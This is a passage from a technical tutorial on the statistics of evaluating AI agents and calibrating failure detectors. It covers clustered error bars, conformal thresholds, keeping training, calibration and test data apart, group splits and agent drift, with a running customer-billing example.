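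The *bootstrap* over sessions gives the same information by resampling. A program draws 60 sessions at random from the 60, putting each one back after drawing it and keeping all five episodes from each. It computes the success rate, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval. In this example the resampled rates have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Drawing single episodes instead would break up the sessions and bring the standard deviation back to about 2.3.

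Both methods require the analyst to choose the right groups. Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, such as the passage when a reading test has several questions about each passage. For the billing team, that unit is the session. Grouping sessions linked by carryover leaves fewer observations. In the replay by Casheekar and Tangirala, it reduces 400 runs to 200 observations.

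### When there are few sessions

Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap both use the sampled sessions to estimate how much sessions differ. In the table above, the six sessions without a single success contribute 96 of the 144. If a team ran only eight sessions like those in the table, there would be a 43% chance that every session had at least one success. The team's estimated success rate would then probably be too high, and its standard error too small. With only one session, both methods give a standard error of zero, because there is no other session to compare it with.

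In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the size of this failure on real evaluation results from two data sets. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each of its school mathematics templates, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software repairs from 12 code repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew small evaluations from each data set, computed a 95% interval by resampling whole templates or repositories, and checked whether the interval contained the score on the full set.

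| Evaluation | Groups in the sample | Intervals containing the full score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| | 20 templates | 93% |
| | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 software repairs | 8 repositories | 91% |
| | 4 repositories | 82% |
| | 2 repositories | 53% |
| | 1 repository | 0% |

Statistical corrections for small numbers of groups exist, but they rely on the groups in the sample. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For the software repairs, Qiu estimated ρ from ten earlier agents' results on the same tasks. The widened intervals contained the full score 94% to 95% of the time, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

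This remedy did not work for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell to 76% with ten templates. ρ also depends on the agent, not only the benchmark, and mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the SWE-bench agents. The billing team could reasonably use a ρ estimated from last month's sessions with the same agent, but using one from a different agent would be riskier.

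### Repeated attempts and new tasks

The same algebra applies to benchmarks in which an agent attempts each task several times in separate sessions, with tasks as the groups.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average success rate into two parts. With M tasks and N attempts at each,

Var(average) = τ²/M + w/(MN).

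Here τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and w is the variance of a single attempt at a task, averaged over tasks. Adding attempts per task reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct calculation gave 7.3 points, and unlimited further attempts at those 20 tasks would have reduced the standard error only to about 7.1.

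For a fixed total number of attempts, the average is therefore most precise when the attempts are spread over as many tasks as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which tasks vary five times as much as attempts at the same task. With 400 attempts in total, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each.

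An average success rate does not show whether an agent reliably solves the same task. One agent might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, while another solves every task half the time. Both have a 50% success rate, and one attempt per task cannot tell them apart. An evaluator has to repeat tasks to see the difference. The first agent has a 50% chance of solving a randomly chosen task three times out of three, and the second has a 12.5% chance.

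*Identical Runs, Different Results* covers one task, with 52 runs of each pairing of agent and model. The runs show in detail how outcomes vary on that task, but not whether the pairing that did best would also do best on another task.

Repeated runs also help when comparing agents with similar scores on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends estimating pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, from several independent runs per task. At the median noise level in its experiments, a researcher needs about 9 runs of each agent through the benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

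### Correlations in agent benchmarks

Mustahsan and colleagues measured how strongly attempts at the same question resemble each other. They used GAIA, a set of questions at three levels of difficulty that require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. They ran 64 trials per question with each of two models that could search the web.

| Benchmark | Questions | ρ for GPT-4o | ρ for GPT-5 |
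|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 53 | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | 86 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | 26 | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 50 | 0.735 | 0.496 |

With correlations this high, running 64 trials per question adds little to the precision of an average. GPT-4o's 3,392 trials on GAIA level 1 give about as much precision as 93 independent trials. One formula in the paper divides the variance by the full number of trials, which would give GPT-4o's accuracy of 22.7% a margin of error of ±1.4 points. The paper's results report an interval of 14.0% to 31.4%, which is about six times as wide and is consistent with the variation between questions. The wider interval is the appropriate one for accuracy on questions of this kind in general.

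Mustahsan and colleagues also use ρ as a measure of consistency, and argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if ρ improves too. This seems mistaken, because a model can have a low ρ even when its results rarely vary between trials of the same question. On GAIA level 3, ρ was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, but their figures imply that the variance between trials of the same question was also lower for GPT-4o, at about 0.04 compared with 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more repeatable because it nearly always failed (its accuracy was 6.6%), and its ρ was low because the questions hardly differed in how often it solved them.

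Other benchmarks range from almost perfect repeatability to large differences between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, the model Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. This gives a ρ of about 0.93, so the 250 attempts provide about as much evidence as 53 independent ones. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. This single example doesn't show how often such differences occur.

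*ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times through a set of planning and optimisation problems. The largest standard deviation between runs was 6.5 percentage points, for the pass rate on easy tasks. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the paper uses the figure only to describe these runs.

An agent's average score can stay stable even when its results on individual tasks change between attempts. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), an agent without memory passed 54.8% of its attempts on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. It solved 65.4% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 43.3% all three times. For agents that learn from one task to the next, the paper instead measures the variation between full runs of the benchmark.

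A high ρ can also have a trivial cause. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that some runs finish without a genuine attempt, for example because the agent ran the wrong specialist model. These runs can account for most of the variance. Suppose the billing team's six sessions without a success all began with an expired password. Without those sessions, ρ falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. But removing runs because of their outcomes can bias the estimate, so the paper reports the variance both with and without them. The billing team should do the same, and should keep those six sessions in its main result if customers' passwords also expire.

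All of these correlations come from attempts at the same task or configuration, so they don't measure how alike five different tickets in one session would be. The ρ of 0.5 in the billing example is therefore only an illustration. Qiu's results suggest that ρ depends heavily on the type of group. It was about 0.74 for variants of one mathematics template but only about 0.04 for repairs in one repository. Even a small ρ matters in large groups. With 20 repairs from each repository, a ρ of 0.037 gives a design effect of 1.7.

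### Are the tasks a sample or a fixed list?

Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a larger population of possible questions, so the luck of the draw contributes to the error. Some developers' error bars leave this contribution out. According to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Anthropic has labelled results with "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Resampling the attempts at each problem, while keeping the same problems, measures only the noise from rerunning the agent. (The post's own complaint is that the label does not make clear whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals.)

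Treating the tasks as a random sample rather than a fixed list can make the error bar much larger. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one agent solved an average of 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 tasks are a fixed list, only the noise between runs counts, and the standard error of that average is about 0.5 points. If they are a random sample of software repairs, differences between tasks contribute a standard error of about 1.5 points, which brings the combined standard error to about 1.6. The figure of 9 runs for a 2-point improvement also includes only the noise between runs.

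One reason to treat the tasks as a fixed list is that nobody drew them at random. They come from 12 Python repositories, so a formula for random samples may give a false sense of how far the result generalises. Some comparisons also concern only the list, such as which of two agents solves more of these 500 tasks. The argument against treating the tasks as a fixed list is that few people who consult a benchmark care about its particular tasks. They want to know how the agent will do on their own tasks.

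The sampling view is therefore the better default for claims about an agent's general ability, though its error bar is best read as a minimum. Milletarì and Kundu point out that independent draws from a population are a modelling assumption, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Similarly, the billing team wants to predict future sessions, so its error bar must include the differences between sessions. Even then, the error bar won't cover a change in the kind of tickets customers send.

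In an intermediate case, an evaluator runs part of a known list to save money. The population is then real and finite, and an estimate from a sample that includes most of its groups has less sampling error than the simple design effect implies. In a study of this case, Qiu compared 100 mathematics problems from 10 templates with 100 problems from 100 templates. The simple formula predicted that the first design would have 2.77 times the standard deviation of the second. The measured ratio was 3.52, because the second design used a large share of the available templates and was more precise than the formula implies. Correcting for the finite number of templates raised the prediction to 3.49.

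### Normal approximations in small samples

Miller's method uses a normal approximation to turn a standard error into an interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested this approximation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating evaluations with known success rates and counting how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The approximation also fails at the extremes. If an agent answers every question correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width.

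For independent questions, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works near 0% and 100%. For grouped questions, they found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group came close to the intended coverage. The test favored that model, because the simulated data came from the same model with the same prior assumptions. In further tests with mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still contained the true value at least as often as the normal ones.

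Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals are usually sufficient when their assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. Qiu's results offer some support for the normal interval, which worked well on samples of only 40 software repairs when the right design effect was used. However, Qiu included only agents that solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks, which leaves out the extreme scores where the approximation is worst.

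For the billing team, how it groups episodes matters more than which interval formula it uses. If it keeps one episode per session and finds 48 successes in 60, the normal interval is 69.9% to 90.1% and the Wilson interval is 68.2% to 88.2%. If it instead treats all 300 episodes as independent, the interval is more than 40% too narrow at ρ = 0.5.

If all 300 episodes succeeded, however, the clustered and bootstrap standard errors would both be zero, and the data would contain no information about ρ. The team could then count only one episode per session, which gives a Wilson interval of 94% to 100%.

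## Why calibration, validation and test data must not overlap

The error bars discussed so far describe chance variation in a single measurement, but building a failure detector takes many measurements. The billing team compares several candidates, keeps one, sets its threshold and then reports how well it works. If the team uses the same trajectories for two of these steps, the chance variation that affected the earlier step also affects the later one. This biases the result, and widening the error bar does not correct it.

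Test data must not overlap with training data, because a detector that memorised the label of every training trajectory would score 100% on them but might be unable to classify any others. Reusing validation or calibration data for testing is also a problem, because the team learns from those data even though the detector does not learn from them directly.

If trajectories share a session or a task, we must also decide where to divide the data. For now, we assume that each trajectory comes from its own session and task.

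### The best of twenty detectors

Suppose the team trains 20 detectors, each of which would classify 80% of future trajectories correctly. Not knowing this, the team runs all 20 on the same 100 validation trajectories and keeps the one with the highest score.

Each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so any one detector has a 13% chance of getting 85 or more right. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 scores that high, and the winner's expected score is 87.2%. If the winner gets 87 right, the usual 95% interval runs from 80.4% to 93.6%, which excludes the true value.

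The detectors need not be equally good for this to happen. The general argument has three premises:

1. Averaged over possible validation sets, each candidate's score equals its true accuracy.
2. In every validation set, the winner's score is at least as high as the score of the candidate that is truly best.
3. The winner's true accuracy is at most that of the truly best candidate.

By the first two premises, the winner's average score is at least as high as the best candidate's true accuracy. By the third, the best candidate's true accuracy is at least as high as the winner's. So on average, the winning score is either correct or too high.

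A separate test set solves the problem because its trajectories had no influence on which detector the team chose. Whichever one they chose, its score on the test set will on average equal its true accuracy, which is 80% in the example.

The overlap matters less in some cases. Detectors trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. If every pair of the 20 scores has a correlation of 0.75, the excess falls by half, to between 3 and 4 points. Using four times as many validation trajectories would also halve it, and choosing among 5 detectors instead of 20 would lower the winner's expected score to 84.6%. If one candidate is truly 95% accurate and the rest are 80% accurate, it nearly always wins, and its score is then almost unbiased.

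A validation set is a good basis for a choice, so the argument doesn't show that the team chose badly. The team just should not publish the winning validation score.

### Setting a threshold

The team also wants false alarms on at most 5% of successful episodes. Split conformal calibration, the simplest form of conformal prediction, can guarantee this on average. We call the permitted rate α (here 5%) and assume that higher scores mean a higher risk of failure.

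1. Freeze the detector. From now on nobody changes its parameters, features or settings.
2. Collect n successful trajectories that played no part in building it, and score each one.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new trajectory scores strictly above the threshold.

With 39 successful calibration trajectories, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the 38th smallest score, the second highest.

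To see why this works, put the next successful trajectory together with the 39. If all 40 are exchangeable and the same frozen detector scores them, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. It sets off a false alarm only if it beats at least 38 of the calibration scores, which puts it in one of the top two places. The probability of that is 2/40, or 5%. Ties can only lower it. In general, the probability is at most

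(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The proof holds even for a poor detector, which keeps to the same false alarm rate but misses most of the failures.

The formula also sets a minimum amount of data. At a 5% false alarm rate with 19 successful trajectories, k is 19 and the threshold is the highest score. With 18, k is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up to 19, but there is no 19th smallest score. The only threshold that keeps the guarantee is then one that no trajectory can exceed, so the detector never raises an alarm. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for stopping agents before they do harm, states the same condition as α ≥ 1/(n + 1). A 1% false alarm rate therefore requires at least 99 successful trajectories.

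The guarantee applies to the average across successful episodes. If the detector raises false alarms on 20% of successes for one-sixth of tickets and on 2% for the rest, the overall rate is still 5%. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) raises this concern about a program that checks surgical videos for a required safety view. The program's standard threshold is set using only videos that do not show the view adequately, just as the billing team's is set using only successes. This threshold limits the rate of wrong confirmations to 10%, but the study's first hypothesis is that the rate is higher on videos that experts disagree about.

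### Why the detector must be finished first

The ranking argument relies on the detector being frozen when it gives the new trajectory an equal chance of every place. Suppose the 39 calibration successes were also in the training set and the detector memorised them. It would give each of them a score of 0, so the threshold would be 0. New successes, which the detector has never seen, would score slightly above 0 and set off alarms, so the real false-alarm rate would be close to 100% instead of the nominal 5%.

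Real detectors memorise less than this, but the error is in the same direction. A detector tends to score the successes it was trained on as safer than new ones, so the threshold comes out too low. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), a study of planning programs for self-driving vehicles, corrected a mistake of this kind. An earlier draft computed its error limits from the data used to fit the planners, and the paper now states that those limits have "no coverage interpretation". The revised version holds out 12 scenes per planner for calibration. At a 10% error rate, k is 13 × 0.9 = 11.7, rounded up to 12, so the limit is the largest of the 12 errors.

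Choosing a detector on the calibration set causes a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose the team calibrates 20 detectors on the same 39 successes and keeps the one that catches the most failures. If the detectors are equally good, use the same scale and make independent errors, the team will tend to choose the one with the lowest threshold, since a lower threshold raises more alarms, both true and false. But that threshold is the lowest because the detector happened to give those 39 successes low scores. Each threshold, taken alone, has an expected false alarm rate of 5%, but the lowest of the 20 typically has a rate of about 13%.

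*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves a guarantee for a language model that answers mathematics problems or withholds its answer. The theorem requires that the model, the scoring rule and the answer checker are fixed independently of the calibration data, because the first step of the proof relies on the fact that applying one fixed procedure to exchangeable problems produces exchangeable scores. If the procedure depends on 300 of the 301 problems, shuffling the problems changes the scores, and this step fails.

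The team can safely look at the training and validation data as often as it likes before the freeze, because the guarantee covers only what happens afterwards.

### Steps that depend on one another

The proof only requires whole trajectories to be exchangeable, so each step within a trajectory can depend on the ones before it.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, make this explicit. They give each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into one for the trajectory:

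S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

Three steps with risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, for example, give a trajectory score S of 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.595. This score would be a true probability only if the steps failed independently, which they rarely do. The guarantee does not require a true probability. Theorem 1 assumes that the calibration trajectories and the next one are exchangeable as complete trajectories, and it allows any dependence between the steps of one trajectory, since each trajectory contributes only one score to the ranking.

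The theorem controls a different error from the one that concerns the billing team. Opoku and Banahene choose the largest threshold at which

(1 + number of accepted failures) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where an accepted failure is a failed calibration trajectory that the detector lets through. The theorem then bounds the probability that the next trajectory fails and the detector accepts it. With 39 calibration trajectories and α = 5%, the rule tolerates one accepted failure. It puts no limit on false alarms, and a detector that rejected every trajectory would satisfy it.

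A guarantee can be nearly worthless if it treats steps as the unit. In *G-CARB*, Yu and colleagues replayed 984 logged episodes for each of two models in AgentDojo, the test environment for attacks. One method they compared controlled a rate per step, calculated as 1 for an episode with harm or 0 for one without, divided by the number of actions the agent took. A harmful act in a twenty-step episode therefore counts as only 5%. The method kept this rate within its limit, but at three of the four reported settings, harm occurred in as many episodes as with no safeguard (13.3% at two settings and 22.5% at the third).

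Lin and colleagues point out that correct probabilities for each step do not give a correct probability for the whole trajectory either. If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed in anywhere from 80% to 90% of trajectories, depending on how often they fail together. A team that wants to estimate how often whole trajectories succeed therefore has to calibrate on whole trajectories.

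### Testing a threshold on its own calibration data

Suppose the team has properly set its alarm threshold at the second-highest score among 39 successes, then measures its false alarm rate on the same 39. Exactly one of them scores above the threshold, so the measured rate is 1/39, or 2.6%. The expected rate on new successes is about twice that.

The 2.6% is too low, and it is also uninformative because it follows from the rule for setting the threshold. Anyone could have calculated it before the team ran the detector, and a program that gave every trajectory a random score would have the same rate. Testing whether the guarantee holds in practice requires successes that were not used to set the threshold.

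The billing team's failures are a partial exception, because the threshold depends only on the scores of successes. If nobody has used a set of failures to train or choose the detector, the team can use them to estimate how many failures the detector catches, even if the team collected them alongside the calibration successes. This helps a team with only 60 failures, because it doesn't have to set any aside for calibration. The exception doesn't apply if the threshold also depends on failures, as it does in ToolChain-CRC.

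### What files and people carry over

Calibration, validation and test data can overlap even when they are stored in separate folders. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes building a program that recognises songs in live concert recordings, and concludes that "derived artifacts inherit the data role of their sources". A threshold chosen using test results therefore belongs to the test set, wherever it is saved. The same is true of a list of candidates ranked by their test results, or a cache of features computed with constants from the test data.

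For the billing team, such an artifact might be the average trajectory length, which it uses to rescale a feature. If the team computes this average over all 300 trajectories before dividing them, information from the test set reaches the training data. The damage is probably slight, because one trajectory hardly changes an average over 300 and the average doesn't use the labels. A list of "words that occur mostly in failed episodes", computed from all 300, is much worse because it does use the labels. The team can avoid both leaks by computing the average and the list from the training set alone, then freezing them along with the detector.

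Yu and colleagues froze the scoring program, the definition of harm, the data-cleaning rules and the list of 102 possible thresholds before dividing their episodes.

Meiklejohn's project eventually deleted 1,120 derived files. They came from two separate failures, only one of which was leakage, so the number doesn't measure how far the leak had spread. One check had passed despite the contamination because it compared a recorded value with one recomputed from a cached baseline, and both came from the same contaminated computation. Such a match shows that the files are consistent with one another, but it isn't evidence that the test data stayed out of them.

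Information from the test data can also reach a system through its developers. Meiklejohn gives the example of a developer who sees from the test results that the program confuses two songs, adds a feature for rhythm and runs the test again. The test labels have then influenced the system, even though they weren't used in training. An AI agent that reads the evaluation report and proposes the next version passes on test information in the same way.

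The recordings are still useful. Meiklejohn argues that a holdout loses its independence only for a particular claim and for the versions of a system that its results influenced. The billing team could train on its old test trajectories or use them to study an unrelated question. It cannot use them to confirm a detector that it adjusted after seeing them, even if it has since started a new branch of the code or forgotten the exact score.

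### How repeated looks wear out a test set

A team that tests a detector, adjusts it and tests again turns its test set into a second validation set. Twenty rounds without any real improvement can produce the same 87% as the twenty candidates above. The overestimate can be even larger if the team uses each result to build the next version.

Suppose someone writes 101 "detectors" that classify each trajectory by a scrambled version of its file name, which amounts to tossing a coin, and tests them all on the same 100 trajectories. The best detector will be right about 62% of the time. Now suppose they reverse the verdicts of every detector that scored below 50% and let all 101 vote. This requires only the 101 overall scores, not the individual test labels. After the reversals, each detector is right on about 54% of the test trajectories on average, and the majority vote is right on about 79%.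 On new trajectories, the vote is still right only half the time.

No honest team would do this on purpose, but a team that keeps every change that raises the test score and drops every one that lowers it is using the scores in much the same way.

A team can limit the damage by deciding in advance what it will test and by keeping some data back. In an earlier study by Chen and Li, for example, their larger model missed both of its error targets on a set of mathematics problems, with 7.5% wrong answers against a target of 6.5%, and 11.5% against 10%, so they changed the scoring rule. To confirm the new rule independently, they used a different collection, from which they had removed every problem used in their earlier work. They drew 300 problems for calibration and 300 for testing, and left the other 484 untouched. According to their log, the program fixed its thresholds 68 milliseconds before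 it opened the test labels. They labelled their later analyses of the original problems as supplementary or retrospective.

### When data are scarce

Strict separation avoids a biased estimate, but an obvious objection is that smaller sets make the estimate less precise. If the billing team divides its 300 trajectories equally among four sets, each set has only 15 failures. If the detector catches 12 of the 15 in the test set, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

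*Nested cross-validation* uses every trajectory for both development and testing, but never tests a detector on trajectories used to train or choose it. The team divides its data into five parts and holds one out. Using only the other four, it trains each of the 20 candidates on three parts and scores it on the fourth, repeating this until each of the four has been used for scoring. It then retrains the best candidate on all four parts and tests it on the held-out part. The team repeats the whole procedure with each of the other parts held out, so all 60 failures contribute to the estimate.

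Nested cross-validation requires the team to train 405 detectors, where a single division of the data would need only 20. More importantly, the result estimates how well the team's *procedure* works, rather than how well one detector works. The five winners may have different features and settings, and the team deploys yet another detector, trained on all the data. The five results also depend on one another, because any two winners share three quarters of their training data, so the simple standard error does not apply.

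The procedure also does not produce a threshold with the guarantee described above. The team could pool the held-out scores of all its successes and take the k-th smallest, but those scores come from five different detectors, and a sixth will score the new trajectory. The ranking argument holds only if the same detector produces all the scores. With 240 successes, the team has enough to set 39 aside for calibration, and should probably do that instead.

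*Cross-fitting* uses the same idea to give every trajectory a score from a detector developed without it. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-fitting to train robots from their own successes and mistakes. It divides the recorded episodes into two halves and trains a separate critic for each half. A critic is a program that estimates how well an episode is going. Each episode is scored by a critic that did not use it for fitting, preprocessing or model selection. The robot then learns from these scores which of its actions to prefer.

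Cross-fitting in *PAVE* requires training two critics, each on only half of the recorded robot episodes. The paper notes that this prevents an episode from influencing its own score but does not prevent "bias or poor support". If no recorded episode contains a certain kind of failure, neither critic will recognise it, however the data is divided.

### A guarantee on average can fail on one split

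The 5% in split conformal calibration is an average over which successes end up in the calibration set and which trajectory comes next. The billing team will calibrate only once, so if its 39 successes happen to have low scores, its threshold will be too low for as long as it uses the detector.

If no scores are tied, 39 calibration successes leave a 41% chance that the detector's true false alarm rate is above 5%, and a 9% chance that it is above 10%. With 399 successes, the chance of exceeding 5% is still a little under one half, but the excess is usually smaller, and the rate is practically never above 10%.

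Chen and Li measured this variation by randomly dividing a pool of 1,000 mathematics problems into calibration and test problems 2,000 times, with a target of 6.5% wrong answers. With 500 calibration problems, the rate of wrong answers on the test problems averaged 6.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points across divisions. With 50 calibration problems, the standard deviation was 2.6 points. In their main experiments, 28 of 36 calibrated settings met their target on the test data. The other eight do not contradict the theorem, because Chen and Li guarantee only that the expected rate stays below the target.

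A team that wants more assurance can choose a threshold that keeps the true false alarm rate at or below 5% with high probability. If it raises an alarm only above the highest calibration score, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of successes in the calibration set. That chance is 38% with the minimum of 19 successes, and it takes 45 to bring it below 10%.

Repeated random divisions show how much a result depends on how the data happen to be split, but they don't create new data sets. Yu and colleagues divided their 984 episodes into halves 200 times and describe the spread in results as sensitivity to the assignment. Their guarantee for this experiment is therefore only that the expected harm, averaged over random divisions of these episodes, stays within the limit. If the 984 episodes are unrepresentative of what agents do, repeating the division doesn't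 correct this, because all 200 divisions use the same episodes.

It would therefore be a mistake to divide the spread by the square root of the number of divisions and report the result as a standard error. For Chen and Li's 500 calibration problems, this would give 1.2/√2,000, or less than 0.03 points. That figure describes how precisely they know the average over divisions of one pool, and anyone can make it smaller by dividing the same pool more times.

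Researchers in other fields also distinguish repeated divisions of the same data from independent data sets. In a study of optical networks, *Conformal Risk Control for QoT-Aware Lightpath Feasibility Under Technology-Driven Domain Shift*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) reshuffled their data ten times and warn that the resulting standard deviations are not standard errors over independent data sets. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (2026) examined 3,600 divisions. One method's average risk was 0.45%, below the limit of 1%, but its risk exceeded the limit in 6.2% of the divisions. The paper gives no confidence interval for that 6.2% because the divisions share users and models.

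### When the agent changes

Disjoint sets are necessary for these guarantees but not sufficient. Suppose the billing team calibrates its detector correctly, and the company then replaces the agent with a newer model. No trajectory of the new agent appears in any of the team's sets, so there is no leakage. But the new trajectories are not exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, so the ranking argument does not apply to them.

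When an agent improves, the same detector threshold can produce a higher error rate, even if the detector is as accurate as before. In an example adapted from Chen and Li, a detector gives each trajectory a probability of success, these probabilities are exactly right, and a company accepts every trajectory with a probability above 0.8. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 2% of all trajectories are failures that the company accepts. If a better agent's probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, twice as many of its trajectories exceed 0.8, and accepted failures double to 4% of all trajectories.

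Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied how much this matters for real agents, using 4,989 trajectories from ten models attempting the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A predictor processed each trajectory from the start and stopped once its confidence in either success or failure reached 95%. Cao left one model's trajectories out of training, applied the predictor unchanged to them, and compared its confidence with the actual outcomes.

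The predictor was overconfident in two cases. When it forecast success for GPT-5 mini, its confidence was too high by a median of 13.8 percentage points, after a correction for how often the models succeed. When it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6, the median excess was 11.1 points. It remained overconfident in both cases when Cao varied the training models, the tasks or the stopping threshold.

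However, the audit did not find a general breakdown. When Cao applied the same predictor to two unseen models, the median difference between their errors was only 1.8 points for forecasts of success and 3.9 points for forecasts of failure. On a second benchmark, TerminalBench, the predictor's confidence never rose high enough to forecast success for the model in question, and the error in forecasting failure did not meet Cao's preset criterion for persistence. So a detector may transfer well to most new agents and badly to a few, and an average over agents would not show which. The ten models also attempted the same tasks, so Cao does not show what happens when the agent and the tasks both change at once.

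Larger changes can do more harm. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a study of robot controllers, set a threshold that a robot's uncertainty score should exceed 10% of the time. On a different suite of tasks, the score exceeded it 39% of the time. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) also found a problem within a single suite. When the controller changed its behaviour in response to its own score, the rate was 33.3%, compared with 15.6% when it did not. (The second figure is itself above the nominal 10%.)

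The same can happen with a detector that intervenes. If the billing detector only monitors the agent, or stops it for good at the first alarm, the team can calibrate the detector on old logs, because it doesn't change what the agent does before the alarm. If the detector warns the agent and lets it continue, the agent may take steps that aren't in the old logs. Yu and colleagues therefore require new trajectories, collected with the warnings switched on, for any safeguard of this kind.

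Before relying on an old threshold, a team can test whether the error distribution has changed. *To Route or to Adapt?* pools 48 errors from the calibration regions with 96 from a new region, shuffles the region labels 10,000 times and recomputes the difference in mean error each time. The actual difference was 18 metres, with a p-value of 0.0035, which is strong evidence against exchangeability. A large p-value would be less informative, because a small sample can easily miss a change that matters.

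Opoku and Banahene propose giving more weight to calibration trajectories that resemble the current ones. They also compute an effective sample size for the weights, (Σw)²/Σw². If ten of 39 trajectories share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 10, which is very small for setting a 5% threshold. Their guarantee under drift needs an assumption about how quickly the risk changes as trajectories become less similar, and the data may not be able to confirm it.

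Calibrating again on the new agent is safer and doesn't require a new detector. When Chen and Li moved their smaller model to a harder set of problems and kept the old thresholds, it answered 9.8% of the problems wrongly with a short limit on its reasoning and 12.8% with a longer one, against a target of 6.5%. Recalibrating the thresholds on 300 of the harder problems lowered the rates to 3.7% and 5.8%. Generating the answers for those 300 problems cost about $1.31 at the shorter limit. It would cost more for an agent that works for an hour on each ticket, and someone would still have to determine which episodes had succeeded.

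## Which trajectories must stay together when the data are split

A team can put every file in exactly one set and still test its detector on data that closely resemble the training data. Suppose the billing team shuffles its 300 trajectories and deals them into three equal sets for training, calibration and testing. Each test episode has four session-mates, the other episodes of its session, and each of these has a 2/3 chance of landing outside the calibration set. The probability that at least one lands inside it is

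1 − (2/3)⁴ = 65/81,

or about 80%. The same holds for the training set. Only about 1 of the 100 test episodes will have all four of its session-mates beside it in the test set.

Suppose that one session began with an expired password and failed all five of its tickets. Every log from that session contains the name of its container, worker-17. If three of the five logs are in the training set, the detector may learn that "worker-17" means failure, and it will then classify the other two correctly in the test. That rule won't help it classify future sessions, because none of them will run in worker-17.

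Episodes from the same session distort the threshold in a similar way when they are in the calibration set. In the extreme case, all successful episodes from a session get the same score. Suppose the team's 39 calibration successes come from 13 sessions, three from each. The threshold is the second-highest score, which equals the highest because the top three scores come from one session. No successful test episode from those 13 sessions can exceed it, so the team would measure a false alarm rate of zero on them. A successful episode from a new session exceeds the threshold if its session ranks first among the 14, which has probability 1/14. The true rate is therefore 7.1%, above the promised 5%.

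A *group split* keeps all members of a group in the same set. Here the team would assign 20 of the 60 sessions to each set, so that no test episode shares a session with an episode in another set. Testing would then reveal the 7.1% rate but not lower it, because the calibration episodes still resemble one another. To restore the 5%, the team can calibrate on one randomly chosen success per session, which requires at least 19 calibration sessions with a success. Six of the 60 sessions have none, so dividing the other 54 evenly would put only 18 in the calibration set.

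Those six sessions cause another difficulty because they contain half of the team's 60 failures. If the team assigns all sessions at random, the test set has an 8% chance of getting none of the six. The team can avoid this by assigning those six separately, two to each set.

### What each split supports

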